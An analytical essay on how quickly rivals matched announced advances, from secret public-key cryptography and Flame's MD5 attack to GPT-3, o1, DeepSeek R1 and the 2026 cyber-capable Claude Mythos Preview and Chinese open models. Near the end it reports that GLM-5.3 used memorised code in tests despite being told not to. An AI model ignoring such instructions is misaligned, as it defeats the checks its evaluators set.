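Flame's makers may have had a better technique and held it back. The cryptographer Matt Blaze, quoted in Network Computing, expected agencies to be very reluctant to risk exposing a new technique in malware. Fillinger and Stevens doubt that this explains Flame, since in 2010 there was no publicly known way to reconstruct an attack from a single certificate. If the makers feared exposure, they could also have used the public code, which would have revealed nothing. One of the paper's reviewers added that if the makers could have run about 2^65 computations, they could have found a collision by brute force instead of designing a clever attack. If they designed the attack because they had to, this suggests a rough upper limit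 on their computing power.

### How long the leads were

| Discovery | Earliest date in secret | Earliest date in the open | Secret lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | January 1970 | May 1975 | 5 years 4 months |
| RSA or its equivalent | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key exchange | January 1974, or August 1976 for the exact method | May 1976 | 2 years 4 months, or 3 months behind |
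| Digital signatures | None known | May 1975 | None known |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1988, when Biham and Shamir began, or 1990, when the method appeared in print | 14 to 16 years |
| Chosen-prefix collisions in MD5 | February 2010 | 2007 | About 3 years behind |

The last figure is the least certain because the makers used their attack in February 2010 but may have had it for years before that. GCHQ's lead on the first line shrinks to under five years if one counts Ralph Merkle, a Berkeley student who began working in autumn 1974 on how to agree on a key over an open channel.

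### What agencies choose to disclose

These cases cannot show how often the agencies are first, because the agencies chose to disclose most of them. Ellis explained in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that cryptography is worth most when adversaries know least about it, and that officials normally allow disclosure only once secrecy has no further benefit. Even then, an agency has more to gain from showing that it was first, which brings prestige, than from releasing a memo that shows it learned something from a journal. The NSA celebrates Ellis, Cocks and Williamson for having "scooped" outsiders. GCHQ's director released two of Ellis's papers to accompany his 2016 speech at MIT about access to encrypted messages, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*.

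The effect can be large. Suppose the agencies are first with one discovery in five, and that they disclose 30 per cent of the cases in which they were first but 2 per cent of the others. Out of a hundred discoveries, the public will hear of 6 in which the agencies were first and 1.6 in which they weren't, so the agencies will seem to have been first 79 per cent of the time.

Historians had a related complaint about the 1997 release. Judith Field, who chaired the British Society for the History of Mathematics, told Campbell that the papers were incomplete and that GCHQ would not provide copies of the originals. GCHQ later published scans that closely match the typed versions of Ellis's and Cocks's papers, so forgery is unlikely, but nobody outside the agency knows what else is in the files. GCHQ did concede that outsiders had discovered some public-key methods first.

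The record also leaves out discoveries that the agencies still find useful, so the agencies may be first more often than the record suggests. The best evidence comes from things they did not choose to reveal. Anyone could test the DES S-boxes once differential cryptanalysis was public, and they showed a long lead. The Flame malware, the other case, showed no lead. Two cases are far too few to estimate how often the agencies are ahead.

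### From secret mathematics to frontier AI

In the 1970s an outsider had good reason to suspect that the agencies were ahead. They employed large teams of mathematicians, had worked on codes for decades, and had an obvious motive, while outsiders had hardly any technical literature to start from. The work also required little more than pencil and paper, so if a good outsider could have an idea, there was a fair chance that someone inside had already had it. The agencies could also read every open journal, so they soon had whatever outsiders published.

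For the most capable AI models, the motive is at least as strong, but the other conditions mostly don't hold. Private firms employ much of the talent, and no state is known to have decades of secret practice at training such models. Training also needs a very large cluster of chips. GCHQ could keep Ellis's idea in a filing cabinet, but a state with a secret cluster has to hide a building, its electricity supply and a great many chip purchases. So, as with wartime bomb factories, failing to find a secret cluster is some evidence that there isn't one.

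Reading the journals helps a state less than it used to. A paper on RSA contains the whole discovery, but a state that reads a paper on an AI model still needs data, computing power and engineers to train one. If the model's weights are open, both the state and its rivals can download the trained model.

When a private company develops an AI capability, this is better evidence that its own government will soon have it than that any government already did. The government may then ask for access, buy it or compel the company to provide it. The NSA's talks with IBM show how closely an agency and a company can work together on a secret. Foreign governments may then try to steal the model.

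A state may also get similar results without a similar model. The claim that the leading cyber powers already had abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview is more plausible if it means they could find similar software flaws than if it means they had such a model, because their agencies employ skilled hackers. But if those specialists need months to find a flaw that a model finds cheaply overnight, they don't have comparable capability.

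## GPT-2, GPT-3 and o1: how soon other developers caught up

AI companies keep secrets for much less time than GCHQ did. They usually announce their results, and rivals usually announce matching ones within a year or two, often with a paper that gives dates. So for several well-known results, we can compare what outsiders believed about the rivals with what the rivals had at the time.

### GPT-2

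On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and could continue a prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI warned in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. Over the following months it released larger versions one at a time and studied misuse between releases, an approach it called staged release in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

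OpenAI acknowledged in its February announcement that "some researchers have the technical capacity to reproduce and open source our results". It hoped only to limit how many organisations would choose to do so at first, and to give the field more time to discuss the risks. In May it said that many developers could already train something as good as its 345-million-parameter version, which was less than a quarter of the full size, and gave this as one reason for releasing that version.

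On 20 August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. None of them had published a full-sized model, so in mid-August several equals of GPT-2 existed but none could be downloaded. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had both adopted staged release, holding back their models for much the same reasons as OpenAI. OpenAI did not name the groups it had spoken with or explain how it had checked their claims, and it said that unreleased proprietary systems were difficult to discuss.

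The chipmaker NVIDIA was more open, and that month it announced a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) lists it as an improvement on GPT-2. But most of the attention went to Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University. On 22 August they released a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 that anyone could download.

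Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They wrote that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had replicated many of OpenAI's results, so a great many other people could too. This is a strong form of inference from one's own results, because the pair deliberately presented themselves as an unimpressive example. The argument is good, but the pair also relied on Grover, the Allen Institute's model, adapting its code and reusing its training settings almost unchanged. Without that code, they would have needed more time and probably more money.

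The Brown team's copy was also not shown to be as good as GPT-2. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. The Brown team gathered pages the same way but had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned them, because OpenAI did not answer their questions. The team reported that the two models had similar perplexities "over most datasets". Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so a perplexity of 20 is like choosing among 20 equally likely words. Two models with the same perplexity may still differ in how well they answer questions or stick to a subject. The sample that the team printed starts by calling recycling a waste of money and ends by inviting the reader to join a recycling network. OpenAI had admitted to similar lapses in GPT-2, and one sample can't show which model was better.

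OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and acknowledged that motivated people could replicate a language model without its help. Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that the replications had made withholding the model pointless, while Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, to which OpenAI belonged, called staged release "a useful experiment". According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023), people were still downloading the students' dataset nearly 500,000 times a month.

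OpenAI had judged its rivals correctly. But these replications are weak evidence about whether anyone had an equally capable model before the announcement, because the replicators had read OpenAI's paper. They knew the model's size, roughly where the data came from and, most importantly, that the method worked.

### GPT-3 and Gopher

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It could do many new tasks when given a few examples in its prompt. In a 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced how similar models spread. The study took about 500 hours and drew on interviews or emails with about 30 experts.

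For a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, no other developer announced a comparable model. In May 2021 the South Korean company Naver announced HyperCLOVA, a 204-billion-parameter model for Korean, though Cottier thought it only 50% likely to be as powerful as GPT-3. In August the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs announced Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters. An observer at the time would have put OpenAI's lead at 12 to 15 months.

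But DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, already had a better model, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. Rae and colleagues report that they trained it for 920 hours, or about 38 days, in November and December 2020. DeepMind then kept it private for about a year, until 8 December 2021, when *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021) announced it. Gopher beat the best published language models on about 81 per cent of the 124 tasks that allowed a comparison. DeepMind can't have known all of these results in December 2020, because many of the tasks came from a collection that dates from 2021.

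GPT-3 had a hold-back time too. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI could have published about four months earlier than it did, and DeepMind about nine months earlier, and that both waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. So the lag between GPT-3 and Gopher has at least three values:

- 18 months from one announcement to the other, which is the release lag.
- 7 months from the publication of GPT-3 to the end of Gopher's training.
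- At least 11 months from one working model to the other, if the four-month estimate is right.

The right figure depends on the question. Seven months is how long DeepMind needed once it had seen GPT-3. The third figure applies to someone at OpenAI who had GPT-3 working in early 2020 and wondered whether DeepMind had a comparable model. DeepMind did not have one then, but it did a year later, when its silence would have suggested otherwise.

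In Cottier's view, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a model like GPT-3, but lacked the insight that very large language models would be so useful and that the gains from size were so predictable. Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that work on larger models started soon after he arrived, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google's other AI teams took longer, and announced a model clearly better than GPT-3, PaLM, only in April 2022. A former Google engineer told Cottier that laboratories like Google had the resources for a GPT-3 even before OpenAI did, but that she wasn't sure it would have been a priority.

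Anyone who counted Google's chips and researchers in May 2020 and concluded that Google must have its own GPT-3 would have made Compton's mistake about the German physicists. Google had the means but had not tried. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had kept quiet, another developer would have needed about six more months, with a range of one to 18, to discover either a model with GPT-3's abilities or the regularities behind it. This is one researcher's judgment about something that didn't happen, but few others have tried to separate what rivals would have found alone from what they learned by watching.

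Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 and published the result, OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after the original. It scored about 2 per cent lower than GPT-3 on average over 14 tests. Developers with less money knew what to build but couldn't afford it. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, had the same aim as Meta but fell short, releasing a weaker model with 20 billion parameters in February 2022. Cottier thinks the main obstacle was getting enough computing power, followed by finding experienced engineers. He found no sign that a university, a very small company or a state laboratory had built a model of GPT-3's class alone in the first two years, though he could only count publicly disclosed models.

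Meta's copy was much cheaper than the original:

| Estimate | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Total computing cost, with experiments and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Better chips account for much of the difference, and public software and published methods also helped. These figures are rough, and GPT-3's final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $33 million, but even the low end is well above Meta's cost. A developer that judges its rivals by its own spending will therefore overestimate what the same result will cost them two years later.

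### o1 and DeepSeek

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI showed that the model's scores rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. But it hid the raw reasoning from users and described the method only in outline, so rivals had much less to copy than they had with GPT-3.

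DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had grown out of a hedge fund, released R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November, ten weeks later. It released R1, an open-weight model, on 20 January 2025, the same day that another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi k1.5. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* quotes several of the scores that DeepSeek reported for R1 and o1. The other scores in this table come from the companies' own announcements. All scores are percentages.

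| Test | o1-preview | R1-Lite-Preview | o1 | R1 | Kimi k1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 44.6 | 52.5 | 79.2 | 79.8 | 77.5 |
| MATH (harder school mathematics) | 85.5 | 91.6 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3 | 58.5 | 75.7 | 71.5 | |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | | | 48.9 | 49.2 | |

R1-Lite-Preview matched o1-preview in mathematics but was far behind it in science, so the lag was ten weeks only in mathematics. R1 was level with o1 on most of these tests, though o1 still did better in science. The AIME set has only 30 problems, and R1's lead there was less than a fifth of one problem, which is too small to be meaningful. The comparison uses the December version of o1, which came out about five weeks before R1, but in September OpenAI had already published a score of about 74 per cent on AIME for an unreleased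 o1. The fairest estimate of the lag is therefore about four months.

R1 surprised many people in the West. On 27 January NVIDIA's shares fell 17 per cent, cutting the company's value by nearly $600 billion. The United States had barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and many observers thought this would keep Chinese developers a year or more behind. DeepSeek had also reported training V3, the model underneath R1, on chips that NVIDIA had weakened to satisfy the export rules. It put the final training run at about $5.6 million worth of chip time, while American companies were spending far more.

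The Americans had the capability themselves, so this was not quite a reverse inference. They reasoned that DeepSeek could not have the capability because it lacked the enormous amount of computing power they had used. But that argument relies on a reverse inference about computing power, since it assumes that nobody could do with less what American companies had not done with less. British rocket experts made the same kind of mistake when they worked out the weight of the V-2 from the only fuel they knew how to use.

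The history of GPT-3 should have made them more careful, since Meta had matched it two years later at about a seventh of the cost. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued at the time that V3's cost was roughly in line with the usual fall in costs. He had an interest in saying so, as he wanted the export controls to continue, but the GPT-3 figures support him. Part of the shock also came from misreading the $5.6 million figure, which DeepSeek had said left out earlier research and experiments. Cottier estimates that the total computing cost for GPT-3 and OPT-175B was three and a half to four times the cost of the final run. The same ratio would put V3 at $20 million or more, not counting salaries or the cost of buying the chips.

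Many observers had also not been paying attention. R1-Lite-Preview, which had been free to try since November, showed directly that a Chinese company had the technique. People who followed the field closely had two months' warning, but the investors who sold their shares in January seem to have learned of it from the newspapers.

#### How much R1 owed to OpenAI

In late January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used the outputs of OpenAI's models for distillation, against OpenAI's terms of service, but did not publish it. DeepSeek later denied deliberate distillation in a peer-reviewed version of its paper, but conceded that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers that OpenAI's models had written, so V3 could have learned from those models indirectly.

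R1's reasoning was probably not simply a copy of o1's. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, which would have been the most useful part to copy. DeepSeek also reported an experiment, R1-Zero, in which reinforcement learning applied directly to V3, without any worked examples of reasoning first, raised its score on AIME 2024 from about 16 to 71 per cent. Other researchers soon got similar effects in smaller models, so the method works. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, wrote that DeepSeek had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1, and he had no obvious motive to flatter a competitor. But none of this shows how good V3 would have been without OpenAI's text in its training data, and a weaker base model would probably have made a weaker R1.

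The two accounts would lead someone at OpenAI to different guesses about what rivals have. If DeepSeek found the method itself, OpenAI should have suspected that others were close even before it released o1. If R1 depended on OpenAI's outputs, a rival could catch up only after a release, and an unreleased model would be safer from imitation. Both accounts are probably partly true. Kimi k1.5 is some evidence for the first, because a second company, Moonshot, reported a similar method and similar scores on the same day as R1, although Moonshot had also seen o1.

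### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school pupils with six problems, each worth seven points. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six problems, for 35 points out of 42. Google DeepMind announced the same result two days later for a version of its Gemini model. Both models worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours per session.

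The companies had their answers marked differently. OpenAI hired three former medallists, who each marked every proof and had to agree on the score, and it published the proofs for others to check. Google DeepMind submitted its answers to the contest's own coordinators, who used the official marking scheme, and the president of the Olympiad confirmed the score. The difference matters because both models scored 35 points, the threshold for a gold medal, so a marker who took off one more point would have reduced either result to a silver. Google's claim is safer because its answers were officially marked, though mathematicians who read OpenAI's proofs did not report a serious error.

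The two-day gap between the announcements is almost no evidence of which company could do it first. The date of the contest determined when both could announce, and Google said it had waited for the official result. Each company may have had a good enough model for weeks or months before there were new problems to test it on.

In the same week, MathArena, a project that tests AI models on new mathematics contests, gave the problems to the leading public models, and the best scored 13 points. Someone judging by the public models would have concluded that no company was near a gold medal, when at least two had reached the standard.

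Either company would have been right to infer from its own result that the other probably had one too. They had similar people and computing power, and Google was publicly known to be trying. In July 2024 its systems had scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they needed people to translate the problems into a formal language and took up to three days on some of them. Companies rarely get such good evidence that a rival has made the same attempt.

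### Comparing the lags

| Result | Date demonstrated | First equal known at the time | First equal known in retrospect | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | NVIDIA's 8.3-billion-parameter model, August 2019 | Private replications, some time before 20 August 2019 | 6 months at most |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | HyperCLOVA, May 2021, or Jurassic-1, August 2021 | Gopher, December 2020 | 12 to 15 months as it seemed then, 7 months in fact |
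| o1 | September 2024 | R1-Lite-Preview, November 2024, in mathematics; R1 and Kimi k1.5, January 2025, more broadly | No earlier one has come to light | 10 weeks in mathematics, 4 months more broadly |
| Olympiad gold standard | 19 July 2025 | Google DeepMind, 21 July 2025 | The same | 2 days between announcements |

Learning of a rival's private model can only shorten the estimated lag, as it did with Gopher, but learning that the leader had its own model earlier than it said lengthens the estimate. Press reports in November 2023 described an OpenAI project called Q*, which later reports linked to o1. If that system already worked well, the true lag to R1 was more than a year, but the reports did not establish what it could do.

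The lags in the table are mostly shorter for the later results, even though OpenAI published less and less about its methods. This is probably because many more companies were by then spending heavily on the same goal, so fewer of them needed OpenAI to show them what was worth trying. Four cases can't separate the effect of this spending from the effect of secrecy, so the shorter lags don't show that secrecy makes no difference. The four cases are also among the most famous results in the field, which every strong rival had reason to match, so they are a poor guide to how fast a rival would match a result it cared less about.

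## Claude Mythos Preview in 2026: who else had it

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, people drew conclusions about three kinds of rival. They expected other American companies to have something similar soon. Most forecasts were that Chinese developers would catch up in about six to eight months. One expert thought that the governments of the leading cyber powers had been doing the same things for years. Government institutes, security firms and Anthropic have since tested many of the companies' models, but there is much less evidence about governments' capabilities.

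### What Anthropic reported

An attacker has to find a flaw in some software and then build an exploit, which uses the flaw to do something the software should not allow. Anthropic claimed a leap in both skills, but its figures show a much clearer leap in building exploits. In March it had written that Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In an experiment on Firefox flaws that the browser's developers had already fixed, Opus 4.6 built a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview built one 181 times when Anthropic later repeated the experiment.

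The new model also found thousands of serious flaws. Platformer reported that one of them, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected through five million automated tests. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic limited access to trusted organisations, including more than 40 large technology companies. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

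Platformer also supported the premise that rivals had in effect been trying to build such a model. It said that Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to hack, and that the danger came from "the same general improvements that every other lab is currently pursuing".

### Small open models

If critics were right, rivals already had similar capabilities. AISLE, a start-up, claimed that some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, Epoch AI counts this as a sign that models were already good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview.

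Recognising a software flaw is easier than finding one. Anthropic had already showcased these flaws, so a tester knew which software to look at and could show a model the right piece of code. Mythos Preview had to search programs whose flaws nobody yet knew about.

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, or self-contained pieces of code, and one contains a serious flaw. A small model detects the flaw 90 per cent of the time, but it also raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the sound functions. In a test that uses only known flaws, it scores 90 per cent and appears to match a much larger model. On the whole program, it raises about 500 false alarms, which an engineer has to sort through to find one real flaw. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, there would be about ten false alarms.

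Epoch AI thinks much of Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws came from its ability to build exploits. A model with this ability can check its own findings, because a working exploit proves that the flaw is real. Small models could still be useful to a defender who has many engineers or can run many cheap searches in parallel. But to show that small models are comparably capable, someone would have to run them on whole programs, without hints about where to look, and count the false alarms.

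The maintainers of curl, a widely used code library, had stronger evidence for the sceptics. Curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had. The earlier tools may have been about as good, or they may have left so little to find that even a much better model would have found almost nothing.

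The results look more impressive on other software. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations and found 142 per cent more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so these organisations were also searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

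So in April many developers may already have been nearly as good as Anthropic at finding flaws. There is no similar evidence that small models could build the exploits.

### How far ahead of the trend it was

Epoch AI measured the jump by combining about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them about building exploits, into one index. Scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview scored about as high as the line would reach seven months later. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the model was probably well ahead of the trend, though how far ahead is uncertain.

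If progress had continued at the old rate, a typical leading model would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026. A developer that usually trails the leaders would have needed longer. These estimates assume that Mythos Preview's jump was a one-off. If it was an early result of something all the laboratories were improving, rivals' models would jump too and reach its level sooner than the old trend predicts.

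### OpenAI and the other American companies

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also came out in April, too soon for OpenAI to have built it in response to the announcement. It is therefore unusually clear evidence of what a rival already had.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested both models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The Institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Nobody defends the network, so success suggests a danger to small, poorly protected organisations rather than to banks.

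Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026). GPT-5.5 was the second, and the Institute suggested that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports. OpenAI seemed to have been level with Anthropic all along.

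In May the Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that the model appeared to have gained new capabilities since its launch. But according to Epoch AI, Anthropic had already given its partners the stronger version on 7 April, and some of the early evaluations had used an older internal version.

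GPT-5.5 was very close to that older version but well behind the one Anthropic's partners were using. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, while Mythos Preview was seven months ahead. The gap was easy to miss because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests, but newer and harder tests showed it.

Someone at Anthropic who concluded on 7 April that OpenAI had a model that could carry out such an attack would therefore have been right. Concluding that OpenAI had comparable capability would have been wrong by perhaps four months of ordinary progress, though that figure is rough because the two models' confidence intervals overlap.

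It is harder to say when OpenAI matched Mythos Preview. UK AISI, the British institute, and CAISI, its American counterpart, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that four publicly released closed models had completed The Last Ones by late July, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Those four may include later Anthropic models, so the count doesn't show when OpenAI caught up. According to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, the security firm Irregular had reported by October that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attack scenarios based on real incidents, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all twelve in its test. The tests were not identical, but both companies had probably passed Mythos Preview's April level by then.

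An estimate based on resources alone would have been nearly right for OpenAI but far too high for Meta, which also has a great deal of computing power and many good researchers. Epoch AI collected scores on another of Irregular's tests, which measures the share of attempts in which a model completes a whole task. Mythos Preview scored 29.2 per cent and Meta's Muse Spark scored zero.

### Predictions about China and open-weight models

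Predictions about Chinese developers and about open-weight models overlap, because Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, spoke to Platformer in April about models that anyone could download. IAPS, an American think tank, was concerned with hostile states. It added seven months, an estimate of how far Chinese AI generally lagged, to the date of Anthropic's announcement.

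The forecasting group Sentinel asked its forecasters to give a date for an open model. In June, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported an estimate of the lag from Andrew Strait of UK AISI. The same month, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Beijing company Z.ai, made a prediction to Elon Musk on X, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

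| Who | When | Prediction | Date it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamos | April 2026 | Open-weight models catch up in finding flaws in "something like six months" | October 2026 |
| IAPS | Spring 2026 | Adversaries could reach the level of Mythos | November 2026 "or sooner" |
| Sentinel | April 2026 | An open model with similar capabilities | 15 December 2026 on average, with a 90 per cent range from May 2026 to May 2028 |
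| Strait | June 2026 | Open models may be only five to seven months behind | September to November 2026, counting from 7 April |
| Tang | June 2026 | A Chinese model on a par with Mythos | By the end of 2026 |

A ChinaTalk podcast with the same title as its article gave IAPS's date as February 2027 instead. Sentinel later estimated a 73 per cent chance that a Chinese model would equal Fable, Anthropic's public version of Mythos, by March 2027. Sentinel defined equality by a score for general ability, so a Chinese model could match Mythos Preview at building exploits and still not count as equal to Fable.

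Tang was the only one of these forecasters who could see a Chinese developer's unreleased work. His prediction may have been based partly on inside knowledge, though company founders also have good reason to promise a lot.

### What the Chinese models could do

The first claims that China had caught up came within three months. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that it performed in roughly the same range as Mythos on targeted flaw-finding tests. ChinaTechNews's *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), which took its story from the Wall Street Journal, said in its text that the model was on a par "in some bug-finding scenarios", a much narrower claim than its headline.

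Government testers rated GLM-5.2 lower. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared it with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) also judged its cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6's.

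Both findings can be true. If Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws, a model could match Mythos Preview at finding them and still be a generation behind at exploiting them. People who read that China had matched Mythos would have thought of the exploits, since they were what made Mythos Preview so alarming.

UK AISI put open models' overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, but warned that this did not predict whether they would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, open models that made no such jump and trailed the trend by 4 to 7 months would reach its level between March and June 2027. IAPS got an earlier date, November 2026, because it implicitly assumed that Chinese developers would make the same jump on schedule.

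Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. The model completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between one success and three can easily be luck, so the average number of steps completed is more informative. Kimi K3 averaged 17, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI had tested and 28.5 for the leading American models in July.

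Kimi K3 did worse at building exploits. ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages, and gives partial credit for each stage towards full control. Kimi K3 achieved full control on none of the 41, while the leading American models did so on about 20. Jordan Schneider, in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, reasonably called Kimi "still pre-Mythos".

Then, on 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would delay releasing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. The main comparisons of exploits and longer attacks come from different testers:

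| Test | Tester | Chinese model | American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, with partial credit | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3: 32% | Leading models: about 76% on average |
| ExploitBench, with partial credit | Z.ai | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits only | Anthropic | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 attempts |
| Anthropic's own exploit test | Anthropic | GLM-5.3: 4%; Kimi K3: 0% | Mythos: 6% |
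| Scenarios completed | Irregular | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10; Gemini 4 Argon: 12 of 12 |

The average for the leading American models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report Z.ai's figures and note that nobody had independently verified them. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) gives the number of attempts in Anthropic's ExploitBench comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives the scores on the company's own test.

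Fasano and colleagues wrote on 29 September that similarly capable models "have now arrived". They were right if capability is measured by the number of complete exploits, because a gap of six successes in 410 attempts could be luck. If the attempts were independent, the 95 per cent interval for Mythos Preview's advantage would run from about minus 3 to plus 6 percentage points.

But two models can nearly tie at such a low success rate and still differ in ability. Mythos Preview presumably made ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws, so its 56 successes could have come from six flaws that it exploited almost every time. GLM-5.3 might exploit the same easy flaws but be worse at the rest. Anthropic's own test adds little evidence, because scores of 4 and 6 per cent differ by only two tasks in a hundred.

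Z.ai's own figures are less favourable to GLM-5.3, which scored far behind Mythos 5 with partial credit. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, as only modestly better at such work. In a separate timed test, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 completed 130 exploit tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247. Z.ai would have had good reason to report a tie if it had found one. It did claim a tie in finding flaws, where GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on a test called CyberGym and Mythos 5 scored 83.8. CyberGym is a poor test of this, because the best models are already near its maximum score, according to Epoch AI.

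Anthropic sells closed models, wants regulation, and had predicted that the ability would spread, so it had reasons to describe a free Chinese model as dangerous. But it also had a commercial reason not to admit that a cheaper rival was nearly as good. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI independently put GLM-5.3 around four months behind the leading American systems, which roughly agrees with Anthropic's estimate. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April, four months before GLM-5.3, so CAISI's estimate does not show which of the two GLM-5.3 had matched.

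The evidence is weaker for longer attacks. Z.ai conceded that GLM-5.3 was better at finding and confirming flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Irregular's results fit this. The best result it had recorded for an open model was three of thirteen scenarios completed, and no open model had completed any until Kimi K3 did in August. But the American models were given different scenarios, and none of these figures is for Mythos Preview.

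Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 used code it remembered from training despite being told not to. Remembered code contributed to about 80 per cent of its successful runs at finding planted flaws in public software. Tests based on published flaws may have the same weakness, which would favour GLM-5.3 over Mythos Preview because GLM-5.3 was trained later and had more time to learn the published repairs.

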